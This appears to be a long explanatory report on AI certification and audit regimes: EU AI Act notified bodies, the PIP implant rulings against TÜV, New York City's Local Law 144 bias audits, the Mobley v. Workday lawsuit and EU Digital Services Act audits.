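A notified body does more than a management auditor. It reviews both the provider's quality system and the technical documentation for the particular AI system. It can ask for the training and test data. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can request access to the trained model.

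### How long a certificate lasts, and what counts as a new system

A notified body's certificate expires after at most four years for a listed use and five for AI in a regulated product, whereas a self-assessment has no expiry date. The provider can renew the certificate after a reassessment.

A system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, no matter who did the original one. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider described in the original documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

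The maker of the loan model had not planned the new income rule when it assessed version 1, and the model's purpose stayed the same, so version 2 meets the definition only if the change affected compliance. Wrong refusals among people with several jobs rose from 10% to 50%, which a regulator could well regard as a failure of accuracy or of risk management. But the engineers looked only at the overall figure, which stayed under 5%, and would have concluded in good faith that no new assessment was necessary.

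A notified body would have somewhat improved the odds of catching the problem, because a provider must tell it about planned changes that could affect compliance, and the body then decides what to do. But the provider has to recognise such a change before it can report it. If the bank itself had substantially modified the model, it would have become the provider under the Act, with all of a provider's duties.

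### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

The Act also imposes duties that continue while the system is in use. A high-risk system must automatically record events that help people spot risks and trace how it operated. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law requires longer. If only this minimum applied, the bank could delete its October logs in April, when some rejected applicants might not yet have found a lawyer. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years after the system goes on the market.

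*Post-market monitoring* means that the provider follows a written plan to actively collect and analyse data on how its system performs with real customers. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell the provider about risks they notice. In the loan case, both the maker and the bank would have had monitoring duties, so neither could easily defend leaving the job to the other. But the Act does not specify which numbers to track, so monitoring under such a plan could still have missed the refusals that mattered.

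Providers must report *serious incidents* to the authorities in the country where they happen. The term covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have up to 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for the most widespread breaches and for infrastructure failures. The 300 refusals might not qualify, since having several part-time jobs is not in itself a protected characteristic. If most of the people affected were women, the case for reporting would be much stronger.

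After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause until it has informed the authorities. This is important for establishing responsibility, because an engineer's first instinct is to fix the fault, and a hurried fix can destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

### The dates after the 2026 changes

Providers of high-risk systems do not have to do any of this yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 and that the resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was in force by late July 2026.

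Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers the rules that define which systems count as high-risk, so it also postpones monitoring and incident reporting for those systems. Some other parts of the Act apply earlier. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, lists new prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026, along with a duty on providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video to meet the Act's transparency rules.

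The 2024 text also exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules began to apply, unless their design later changed significantly. A supplier that sells a product before the deadline and makes no significant design changes could therefore stay outside the scheme for years. There is no record yet of how notified bodies perform under the AI Act, or of how courts treat them when they fail. The closest evidence comes from medical devices.

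### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

PIP made silicone breast implants in the south of France. A 1993 EU directive on medical devices let manufacturers choose a procedure in which a notified body approved their quality system and then checked periodically that they were following it. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, which first approved its quality system in October 1997. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the implant's design and certified it in March 2004.

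The approved design specified a medical silicone gel supplied by NuSil. From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with an unapproved gel. TÜV renewed its approval of PIP's quality system that month, and again in 2004 and 2007. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

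PIP used the advance warnings to switch production back to the approved gel before each visit and hide the traces of the other one, according to Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (2020). The French medical products regulator discovered the substitution during an inspection in March 2010. Health authorities advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because the shells could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast implant* (2024) puts PIP's worldwide sales of the substandard implants at around one million.

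French courts convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud, but this did little for the women financially. PIP had gone into liquidation within two weeks of the inspection, while TÜV was still in business.

### What the EU court held in *Schmitt*

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The Bundesgerichtshof then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body.

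The first question was whether TÜV should have made unannounced visits, tested implants or read the business records. Under the directive, a notified body "may" make unannounced visits, so TÜV could argue that it could decide for itself whether to take such measures. The Court of Justice agreed that notified bodies need some discretion and found that they had no general duty to do any of the three.

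But the directive also required a notified body to suspend or withdraw a certificate when a manufacturer stopped meeting the rules, and that duty would be pointless if the body could ignore signs of non-compliance. The court therefore held that notified bodies must be alert, and that when they have evidence that a device might not comply, they must take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. An unannounced visit, otherwise optional, can then become mandatory.

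The court also considered whether patients could sue the notified body. It found that the whole procedure, including the notified body's part in it, exists to protect the people who receive the device. But the directive did not mention a right to compensation, and the court declined to find one, even though the directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance. The court left such claims to national law, provided that it treated them no worse than similar domestic claims and did not make them practically impossible to win.

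The ruling left national courts to decide whether their own law allowed a claim and whether TÜV had any sign that something was wrong.

### France: the missing gel

The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) was the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), upheld the finding of breach. Both courts relied on a comparison of PIP's gel purchases with its implant production, which needed no knowledge of chemistry. In 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it.

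PIP had removed its purchases of the unapproved gel from the computerised purchasing records but had not faked any purchases of the approved one, leaving a visible gap in the records. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, and told criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. The French courts considered the gap an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, which would have caught PIP before it could hide the gel. Asking NuSil how much it had delivered would also have confirmed the problem.

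TÜV had some reasonable arguments. Auditors work by sampling, and reconciling one gel with one type of implant meant sorting through many raw materials, products and leftover stocks. TÜV also argued that only facts a notified body actually knows can oblige it to investigate further, and that reported ruptures had stayed at around 0.04% until 2007, about average for the industry. The Cour de cassation was not persuaded. Under its approach, a certifier that has the relevant records cannot defend itself by saying it missed what they plainly show. The case would have been much harder if purchases had been 10% or 20% short, rather than absent for a whole year.

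The courts also held TÜV's French sister company liable, since it had taken part in the audits as a subcontractor.

The courts disagreed about which years TÜV was liable for. The Aix court made it liable for implants that carried the CE mark from April 2001 to March 2010. The Cour de cassation overturned this part because it contradicted the Aix court's own findings. PIP began the fraud in late 2002, and the Aix court had said that TÜV should have noticed the anomaly at an audit in November 2004, so TÜV's mistake could not have caused an injury in 2001. The case went to the appeal court in Lyon to settle the damages. In a separate case, a Paris appeal court had limited TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

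For a woman with an implant from 2005, the choice of starting date could therefore matter as much as the finding of negligence. She could claim even if her implant had not ruptured. In a companion ruling, the Cour de cassation recognised that women with the unapproved gel lived with uncertainty and a higher risk of complications, and that the fraud had infringed their right to respect for their health.

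Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each in compensation, according to their lawyers. In January 2024, Implant Register reported that TÜV had been ordered to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of whom came from Britain. TÜV's lawyer criticised that ruling and recommended an appeal. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two further Cour de cassation rulings, from January and June 2024, in which the court again accepted that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that the circumstances called for.

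### Germany: a right to sue, and no winners

German courts applied the same EU ruling but reached very different results. Schmitt lost in June 2017. The lower court had found that TÜV's regular, announced visits were sufficient because nothing had aroused suspicion, and the Bundesgerichtshof was bound by that finding.

Three years later, the same court heard a health insurer's claim for €50,287.15 for operations on 26 women. The court first held that the contract between PIP and TÜV did not protect patients. PIP had signed it to get its product onto the market. The women had not chosen their implants because of TÜV's work, which they could not see, and the CE mark was a legal requirement for every such device, not a special seal of quality.

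The insurer had more success under tort law. German law allows a claim against someone who breaks a rule meant to protect people like the claimant, and the Bundesgerichtshof held that the rules on notified bodies were of this kind. The court reasoned that certification in Europe takes the place of approval by a state authority, which could face a claim for damages if it were careless. It also reasoned that a notified body would have a financial reason to be lax if a manufacturer could sue it for being too strict but patients could never sue it for being too lax.

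The judgment established that patients could sue, but not that TÜV had done anything wrong. The Bundesgerichtshof assumed a breach for the sake of argument and sent the case back to the court in Nuremberg for findings. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) announced in November that a court had dismissed the last German claim, after more than 240 similar decisions. The company says German courts agreed "across all instances" that it had acted responsibly. That is an overstatement, since the 2020 judgment expressly left the question open, but the number of dismissals is still striking. TÜV says courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

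French and German courts disagreed more about the facts than the law. Both accepted that a notified body must act on warning signs and that patients may sue if it doesn't. French courts saw a warning sign in the purchasing records, while the German court in Schmitt's case saw no grounds for suspicion. A certifier that did the same work in both countries could therefore be found negligent in one but not the other.

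### How far the comparison with AI goes

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* treats *Schmitt* as a case with consequences for private certification across EU law, as well as for implants. The AI Act belongs to the same family of legislation, and many of its rules on notified bodies resemble those in the 1993 directive. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, which approves a quality system and audits it periodically. If the system stops complying, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault. The body must also carry liability insurance and take responsibility for its subcontractors' work. Like the 1993 directive, the Act does not specify whether an injured person can sue the notified body.

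A court could therefore apply the reasoning in *Schmitt* to AI almost unchanged. The notified body would have to act on signs of trouble, and national law would determine who could claim. Such a claim would be based on the notified body's own fault and would be separate from the EU Product Liability Directive, which applies mainly to manufacturers and other suppliers.

Unlike the PIP implants, most AI uses listed in the AI Act will have no notified body. If only the maker had assessed a credit-scoring model, a rejected loan applicant would have no careless certifier to sue. The comparison is much closer for an AI system inside a medical device, where outside assessment is routine. Device law has also become stricter since the scandal. The regulation that the EU adopted in 2017 to replace the directive required unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests on product samples.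 The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies provides for periodic audits and additional tests but has no equivalent rule on unannounced audits.

PIP also committed deliberate fraud, whereas nobody at the loan company meant to deceive anyone. Most faults in AI systems will probably be unintentional, like the income rule, rather than deliberate, like the gel. Surprise visits are a good way to catch fraud, but they do little about problems the staff have not noticed.

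Fraud is still possible with AI, and could be harder to detect. Buying silicone leaves an invoice, but a developer can copy a model at almost no cost, show the auditor a cautious version and sell a different one. To detect such a switch, a notified body could record a *hash* of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and later compare it with the hash of the model in use. This would take about as little effort as asking NuSil for its delivery figures. It would not reveal changes to the filters or tools around the model, and a mismatch would often be innocent, because developers update models far more often than PIP was supposed to change its gel.

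The type of harm could also matter. The German court allowed claims against notified bodies because the device rules protect patients' health. The AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so a person wrongly rejected by a biometric system could argue that the Act's rules are meant to protect them too. No court has yet ruled on that argument, which would extend liability beyond the PIP cases, where the claims all arose from implants that could injure the women who had them.

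Certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001 carry out no statutory task, so the German reasoning about protective rules would be hard to apply to them. But the Bundesgerichtshof distinguished the PIP contract from those in which someone commissions an expert opinion to win a third party's trust. In such cases, German law may let the third party claim under the contract if the expert was careless. Companies mostly obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to reassure customers, so a bank that bought the loan model because of one might have a better contractual argument against the certifier than the PIP patients had against TÜV. The bank would still have to show that the certifier had audited the management system badly, not just that the model was bad.

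## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City and the Workday lawsuit

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that rely on hiring software to have an outside auditor count each year how many women it rejects, and to publish the results. An auditor can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001 without doing this count. Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial AI products, but it applies only to the employers that use them. In California, a rejected job applicant named Derek Mobley is suing the software company Workday, and a federal judge has let the case proceed.

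### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City enacted the law in December 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools". According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official answers to common questions, a tool falls into this category if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling or a similar technique, helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote, and replaces or substantially assists human discretion. Screening out applicants at an early stage counts as helping with a hiring decision.

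The third condition excludes a lot of software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists three ways to meet it: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached another way. If a company tells its recruiters to give the score and the interview equal weight, the law does not apply. The law also does not apply to a tool that searches old résumés for people to invite, because those people have not applied for the job.

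Employers and employment agencies must make sure an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have a direct financial interest in either, or have helped develop, sell or use the tool. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer is still responsible for making sure it is done.

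The employer then posts a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the results for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The summary also includes the number of applicants the auditor could not place in a group. The employer must notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces these duties, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. It refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights rather than ruling on them itself.

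### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If a company's software selects 200 of 500 male applicants and 120 of 400 female applicants, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

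US enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This *four-fifths rule* is only a rule of thumb. In the example, eight more successful women would have raised the ratio to 0.8, which is too small a difference to separate a fair employer from an unfair one. Whether the ratio is above or below 0.8 does not determine whether an employer broke the law.

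Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.75 for women has to publish the summary and can then keep using the software. It does not have to correct the tool, explain the gap or contact the women it turned down. Federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, and the published figure could help someone bring a case under them.

Employers have a reason to keep a bad audit result to themselves. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) puts the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the city's law at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more. No federal body had promised employers a safe harbour for results they published under a local law.

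### Pooled, missing and invented data

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are hiring for very different jobs. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time. The table extends the example with a second invented employer that has the opposite problem.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
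|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.75, for women |
| Employer B | 150 of 500 (30%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 0.75, for men |
| Both together | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 0.97, for men |

Each employer falls below 0.8 on its own, but their combined audit, which both could post, looks almost perfect. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because the guidance's sample calculation appears to merge all the data and so blur differences between jobs and even between employers.

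Many applicants also decline to state their sex or race. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 published audits they could find up to early November 2024, and 83% of them lacked this information for some applicants. They calculated how far each ratio could move if all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group. Suppose another 100 applicants in the first example had not stated their sex. If all 100 were women whom the software rejected, the selection rate for women would be 120 out of 500, or 24%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 100 were women whom it selected, the rate would be 44% and the ratio 1.10.

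Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test might really have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assigned these people to groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty for a document that some employers present as evidence that their software is unbiased.

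If an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and the city doesn't regulate how it is created. About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, which treats everyone alike and so can't show how the tool treats real people.

### How many employers publish an audit

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might. The students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. Eighteen employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both.

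The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers emailed to applicants. About a third of the employers had no openings in New York at the time. But among the 267 that had openings there, the students found only 14 audits and 12 notices.

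Whether an employer needs an audit depends on how it uses the software, so the numbers do not show that some 95% of these employers were breaking the law. Two employers might buy the same software. One interviews whoever gets the ten highest scores, so it needs an audit. The other has a manager read every application and treat the score as a minor factor, so it does not. If neither posts anything, only the first is breaking the law, but an outsider cannot tell them apart.

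Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. A missing audit could mean that the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is not covered, has never heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor, or has a completed audit that it prefers not to publish. Some of these reasons are lawful, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge an employer's view that the law does not cover it. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said that it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, so the law had changed at least that company's practice.

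The audits that employers did publish looked good. Of 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study, only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later reported that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference is because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. A single audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, so a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later collection.

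### What the auditors said

Auditors suspect that employers publish selectively. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* between July and December 2023. Wright and colleagues, who drew on the same interviews, report that several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Some interviewees thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. The interviewees were a small group with a commercial interest in more auditing, but selective publication would explain why the published ratios were so favourable.

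Getting data was often the hardest part of an audit. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but the vendor may have the records the auditor needs and has no obligation to share them. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or race, and concluded that their software could not be biased. Another had no data on sex and assumed half its applicants were women because about half the US population is. The city forbids auditors from guessing such data, but Groves and colleagues heard that some inferred race and sex from names.

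Interviewees also disagreed about what independence requires. Some thought an auditor should only measure and report, while others saw nothing wrong with also advising the client on how to improve. A few early audits came from another department of the employer, which seems to conflict with the city's rule that an independent auditor cannot work for the employer. One auditor said it would be easy to pick the rows of a client's data that "would give stellar results", but claimed they would never do so.

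Most of them liked the aim of the law. One compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. Some said an audit had led their clients to document their AI systems for the first time. This benefits the employer's staff more than applicants.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the enforcement ineffective. The auditors called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper, 75% of these calls never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

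The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and where the company posted the results. The department has declined to investigate all of them fully, so it is unknown how many were actual violations. The companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so neither review covered the much larger number of employers that had published nothing.

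The two reviews of the law disagree on what the city can do about those employers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the department had no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that it had that power but rarely used it. In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It refused to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint or to study why it received so few complaints, but it fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations. Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, expect more consistent enforcement as a result. The refusals are a reason to be less optimistic, because applicants who don't know that software screened them will not complain about it, even if the helpline works perfectly.

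### Mobley's claim against Workday

Workday provides the web pages on which many large companies collect and screen job applications. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), an early ruling, summarises Mobley's allegations. He is Black, over forty, and has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and every employer has rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour.

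The time of that rejection suggests that software made the decision, but not that the software used AI. A simple rule set by the employer, such as rejecting anyone without a particular licence, could also produce a rejection at one in the morning.

Mobley argues that Workday's tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, older or disabled. His main legal theory is *disparate impact*, under which a practice that looks neutral can be illegal if it harms a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended the harm. Judge Rita Lin let this claim continue. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had not adequately alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate.

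Workday's first defence was that it sells software and does not employ the applicants its customers reject. US laws against job discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies, and Lin agreed that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an employment agency. But the same laws define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. Lin reasoned that companies should not be able to escape liability by delegating traditional functions such as hiring. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* notes that she also relied on a 1984 appeal ruling, which held that an agent can itself be liable when an employer delegates traditional employer functions to it.

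Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had handed over such a function, since the software rejected applicants as well as recommending them. In Lin's view, software that does this takes part in the decision and is not "simply implementing in a rote way" the employer's criteria. On that reasoning, a vendor would probably not be an agent if its program rejects everyone without a driving licence because the employer asked for that, but it might be one if its model selects promising résumés by criteria the employer did not choose.

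At this stage of a case, a judge has to assume that the allegations are true. Lin decided only that Mobley had a plausible claim. No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone or that it acted as its customers' agent.

### The collective, and the evidence it lacks

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide *collective action*, which people with similar complaints can choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal test as a low bar. The plaintiffs had to allege a single policy that affected them all, and Lin accepted that Workday's use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants could be such a policy. More than 15,000 people have joined.

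The plaintiffs then tried to obtain the evidence they would need, and lost on two important points. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to hand over the data, code or results from its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected this material because Workday had run the tests under its lawyers' direction to get legal advice.

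Beeler also ruled that Workday could not be made to produce its customers' applicant data. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), customers own their content under Workday's standard contract, so the court found that Workday lacked the necessary control over it. The plaintiffs would presumably have to ask the hundreds of employers for the records.

The ruling on bias tests limits how useful internal checks are after someone has been harmed. In the loan example, a court could use the January test file to establish what the maker knew, but if the maker's lawyers had commissioned the test, the rejected applicants might never have seen it. Similarly, the best existing evidence on whether Workday's software is biased may be in files that neither the plaintiffs nor the public can read, although companies have a legitimate reason to want confidential advice about their legal risks.

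Workday has lost several other arguments. HR Dive reports that Workday tried to have the age claim dismissed, arguing that federal law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeal courts elsewhere have taken that view, but Lin did not. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in June 2026 she kept claims under California law in the case, and that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question. Workday can presumably raise that question again after a final judgment, so the age claim could still fail on appeal.

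The current dispute is over who can sue together. The plaintiffs have asked for *class* status on claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Class status would cover everyone who fits the description without their having to sign up. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. According to the summary of its filings in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says the classes could include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. The case concerns three features built by two companies, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them.

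Workday also says that for most of the 15,000 people in the collective, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had did not include it. These are serious gaps in a case about age discrimination, but they exist partly because applicants do not hold the records and cannot see whether an employer has turned a feature on.

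Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same experience, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This shows that a rejection is not in itself a sign of AI screening, but it does not show that the software had no effect. Most job applications fail anyway, so people would report plenty of rejections from both groups even if the software made their chances somewhat worse. Finding out whether it did would require comparing success rates by age, using the missing data.

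Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### The employer's duty and the vendor's liability

Under Local Law 144, the city can fine an employer for skipping an audit, but it has little power over a vendor based elsewhere. The Mobley case targets the vendor directly. If Mobley wins, a vendor could be liable for discrimination across all of its customers, which would give it a much stronger reason to fix a biased model than a bad audit on one employer's website would.

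New York's audit law and the Mobley lawsuit also cover different groups. An audit only has to examine sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer could comply fully with the law and never learn whether its software disadvantages older or disabled applicants. The most advanced part of the Mobley case concerns age. One of the three Workday features, Fetch, finds past applicants for recruiters to consider, and the city's exemption for searching old résumés might well put it outside the law.

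Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. If this is true and the software's score has little influence, Workday looks less like an agent and the employer probably does not need an audit. Both defenses are weaker if the score usually determines who is rejected. An employer that publishes an audit comes close to admitting that the software plays a large part in its decisions, and a plaintiff suing the vendor could use that. This may be why one employer in the Cornell study posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

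The city's notices could also help with the problem Workday has raised about the collective, because an applicant who received one would at least know that the employer was using a screening tool. But the Cornell students found only 13 such notices at 391 employers.

### What an audit can prove about one rejection

An impact ratio or a vendor's test usually cannot show why a particular person did not get an interview. In the first example, the software turned down 280 women. At the men's selection rate, 160 women would have gone forward instead of 120. If the men and women were equally well qualified, about 40 of the 280, or one in seven, were turned down because of the gap. The rest would have been turned down anyway, and the ratio does not show which women are in which group. A woman who had only this figure could not show that bias was more likely than not the reason she was turned down.

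The ratio is more useful in a disparate impact case, which starts with how a practice affects a group. But it helps only if it describes the employer, job and period at issue, and a ratio calculated from pooled data may not describe any of them. Workday also argues that no one who joined the collective has shown an injury traceable to its software.

Evidence about one applicant would have to come from the records of their application. An investigator would need to know whether the feature was on, what score it gave, and whether the recruiter saw the score before deciding. The score probably mattered a great deal if the recruiter never opened the application, but it may not have mattered at all if the recruiter read the application and wrote down a reason for the decision.

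An investigator with the right version of the model could also run an experiment. Mobley's résumé states that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, and a model could infer his race, sex and approximate age from this. The investigator could change only the college and the year, then resubmit the résumé for the same job. If the score rose sharply, that would be good evidence that those details had lowered his score, and much better evidence than an impact ratio. It still would not prove that the employer had relied on the score.

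An employer's auditor could probably find the application and the recruiter's notes but might not get access to the model. The vendor has the model, but its customers own the application data. The experiment is therefore possible only if both companies cooperate, or a court orders them to, and if they kept the old version of the model and its settings. They may not have kept these for applications that date back to 2017.

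### What Workday's certificate could show

Workday's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not help with that experiment, because it covers only the company's management of AI. If its scope includes the three disputed features, it is some evidence that Workday has a procedure for assessing how those features affect people. But the standard dates from 2023, so no certificate under it could describe how Workday managed its software in 2017, when Mobley began applying.

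The certificate might count for more in a negligence case. Disparate impact does not depend on how careful a company was, so a well-run company can still be liable for a tool that disadvantages older applicants. Evidence of how careful Workday was would therefore not help either side much.

Workday's customers have good reason to ask about the certificate before buying. But a New York employer that uses the software to screen applicants cannot post the certificate in place of the yearly audit, because the city requires selection rates and impact ratios.

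## Yearly outside audits required by law in the EU and Illinois

Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) have a much larger job than New York's bias auditors, who calculate a few ratios. They must decide whether a company such as Meta or TikTok obeys dozens of legal duties, several of which concern the AI that chooses what people see. They have published reports since late 2024. From January 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers. No other US state requires this. No auditor has carried out an Illinois audit yet, so the European reports are the best available evidence of how such audits might go.

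### What Article 37 requires

The DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. Every year these services must assess their *systemic risks*, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take steps to reduce them. They must explain how their *recommender systems*, the software that picks and ranks posts or videos, work, and offer a version without profiling of the user. They may not show children advertisements based on profiling. Article 37 requires each company to pay an independent auditor to check all of this at least once a year.

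For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative opinion normally makes the overall opinion negative. As Google explains in its response to its second audit, if an opinion is not fully positive, the auditor should recommend what to change and, where applicable, by when. The company then has a month to set out what it will do. It may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons.

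The EU's detailed rules for these audits require reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first auditors followed ISAE 3000, the IAASB standard that defines those levels. They inspected documents and settings, watched staff carry out procedures, interviewed managers and repeated some procedures themselves. These methods come from financial auditing and suit controls that stay the same until somebody changes them, whereas a recommender system keeps learning from new data.

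### Two rounds of results

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares that round with the next one, which covered 23 services.

| Opinions on individual duties | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
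| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG is summarising its own profession's work, and these percentages add up to 100 only because they leave out duties on which an auditor reached no conclusion. The overall opinions look much worse, since 19 of the 23 services received a negative one in 2025 and only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one. A company can therefore fail its audit while complying with almost everything, so readers learn little from the overall opinion alone.

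Platforms must promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. Services failed this duty more often than any other in 2025, when auditors gave 43% of them a negative opinion on it, up from 15% a year earlier. The duty suits an auditor, who can pull a sample of reports and check the dates.

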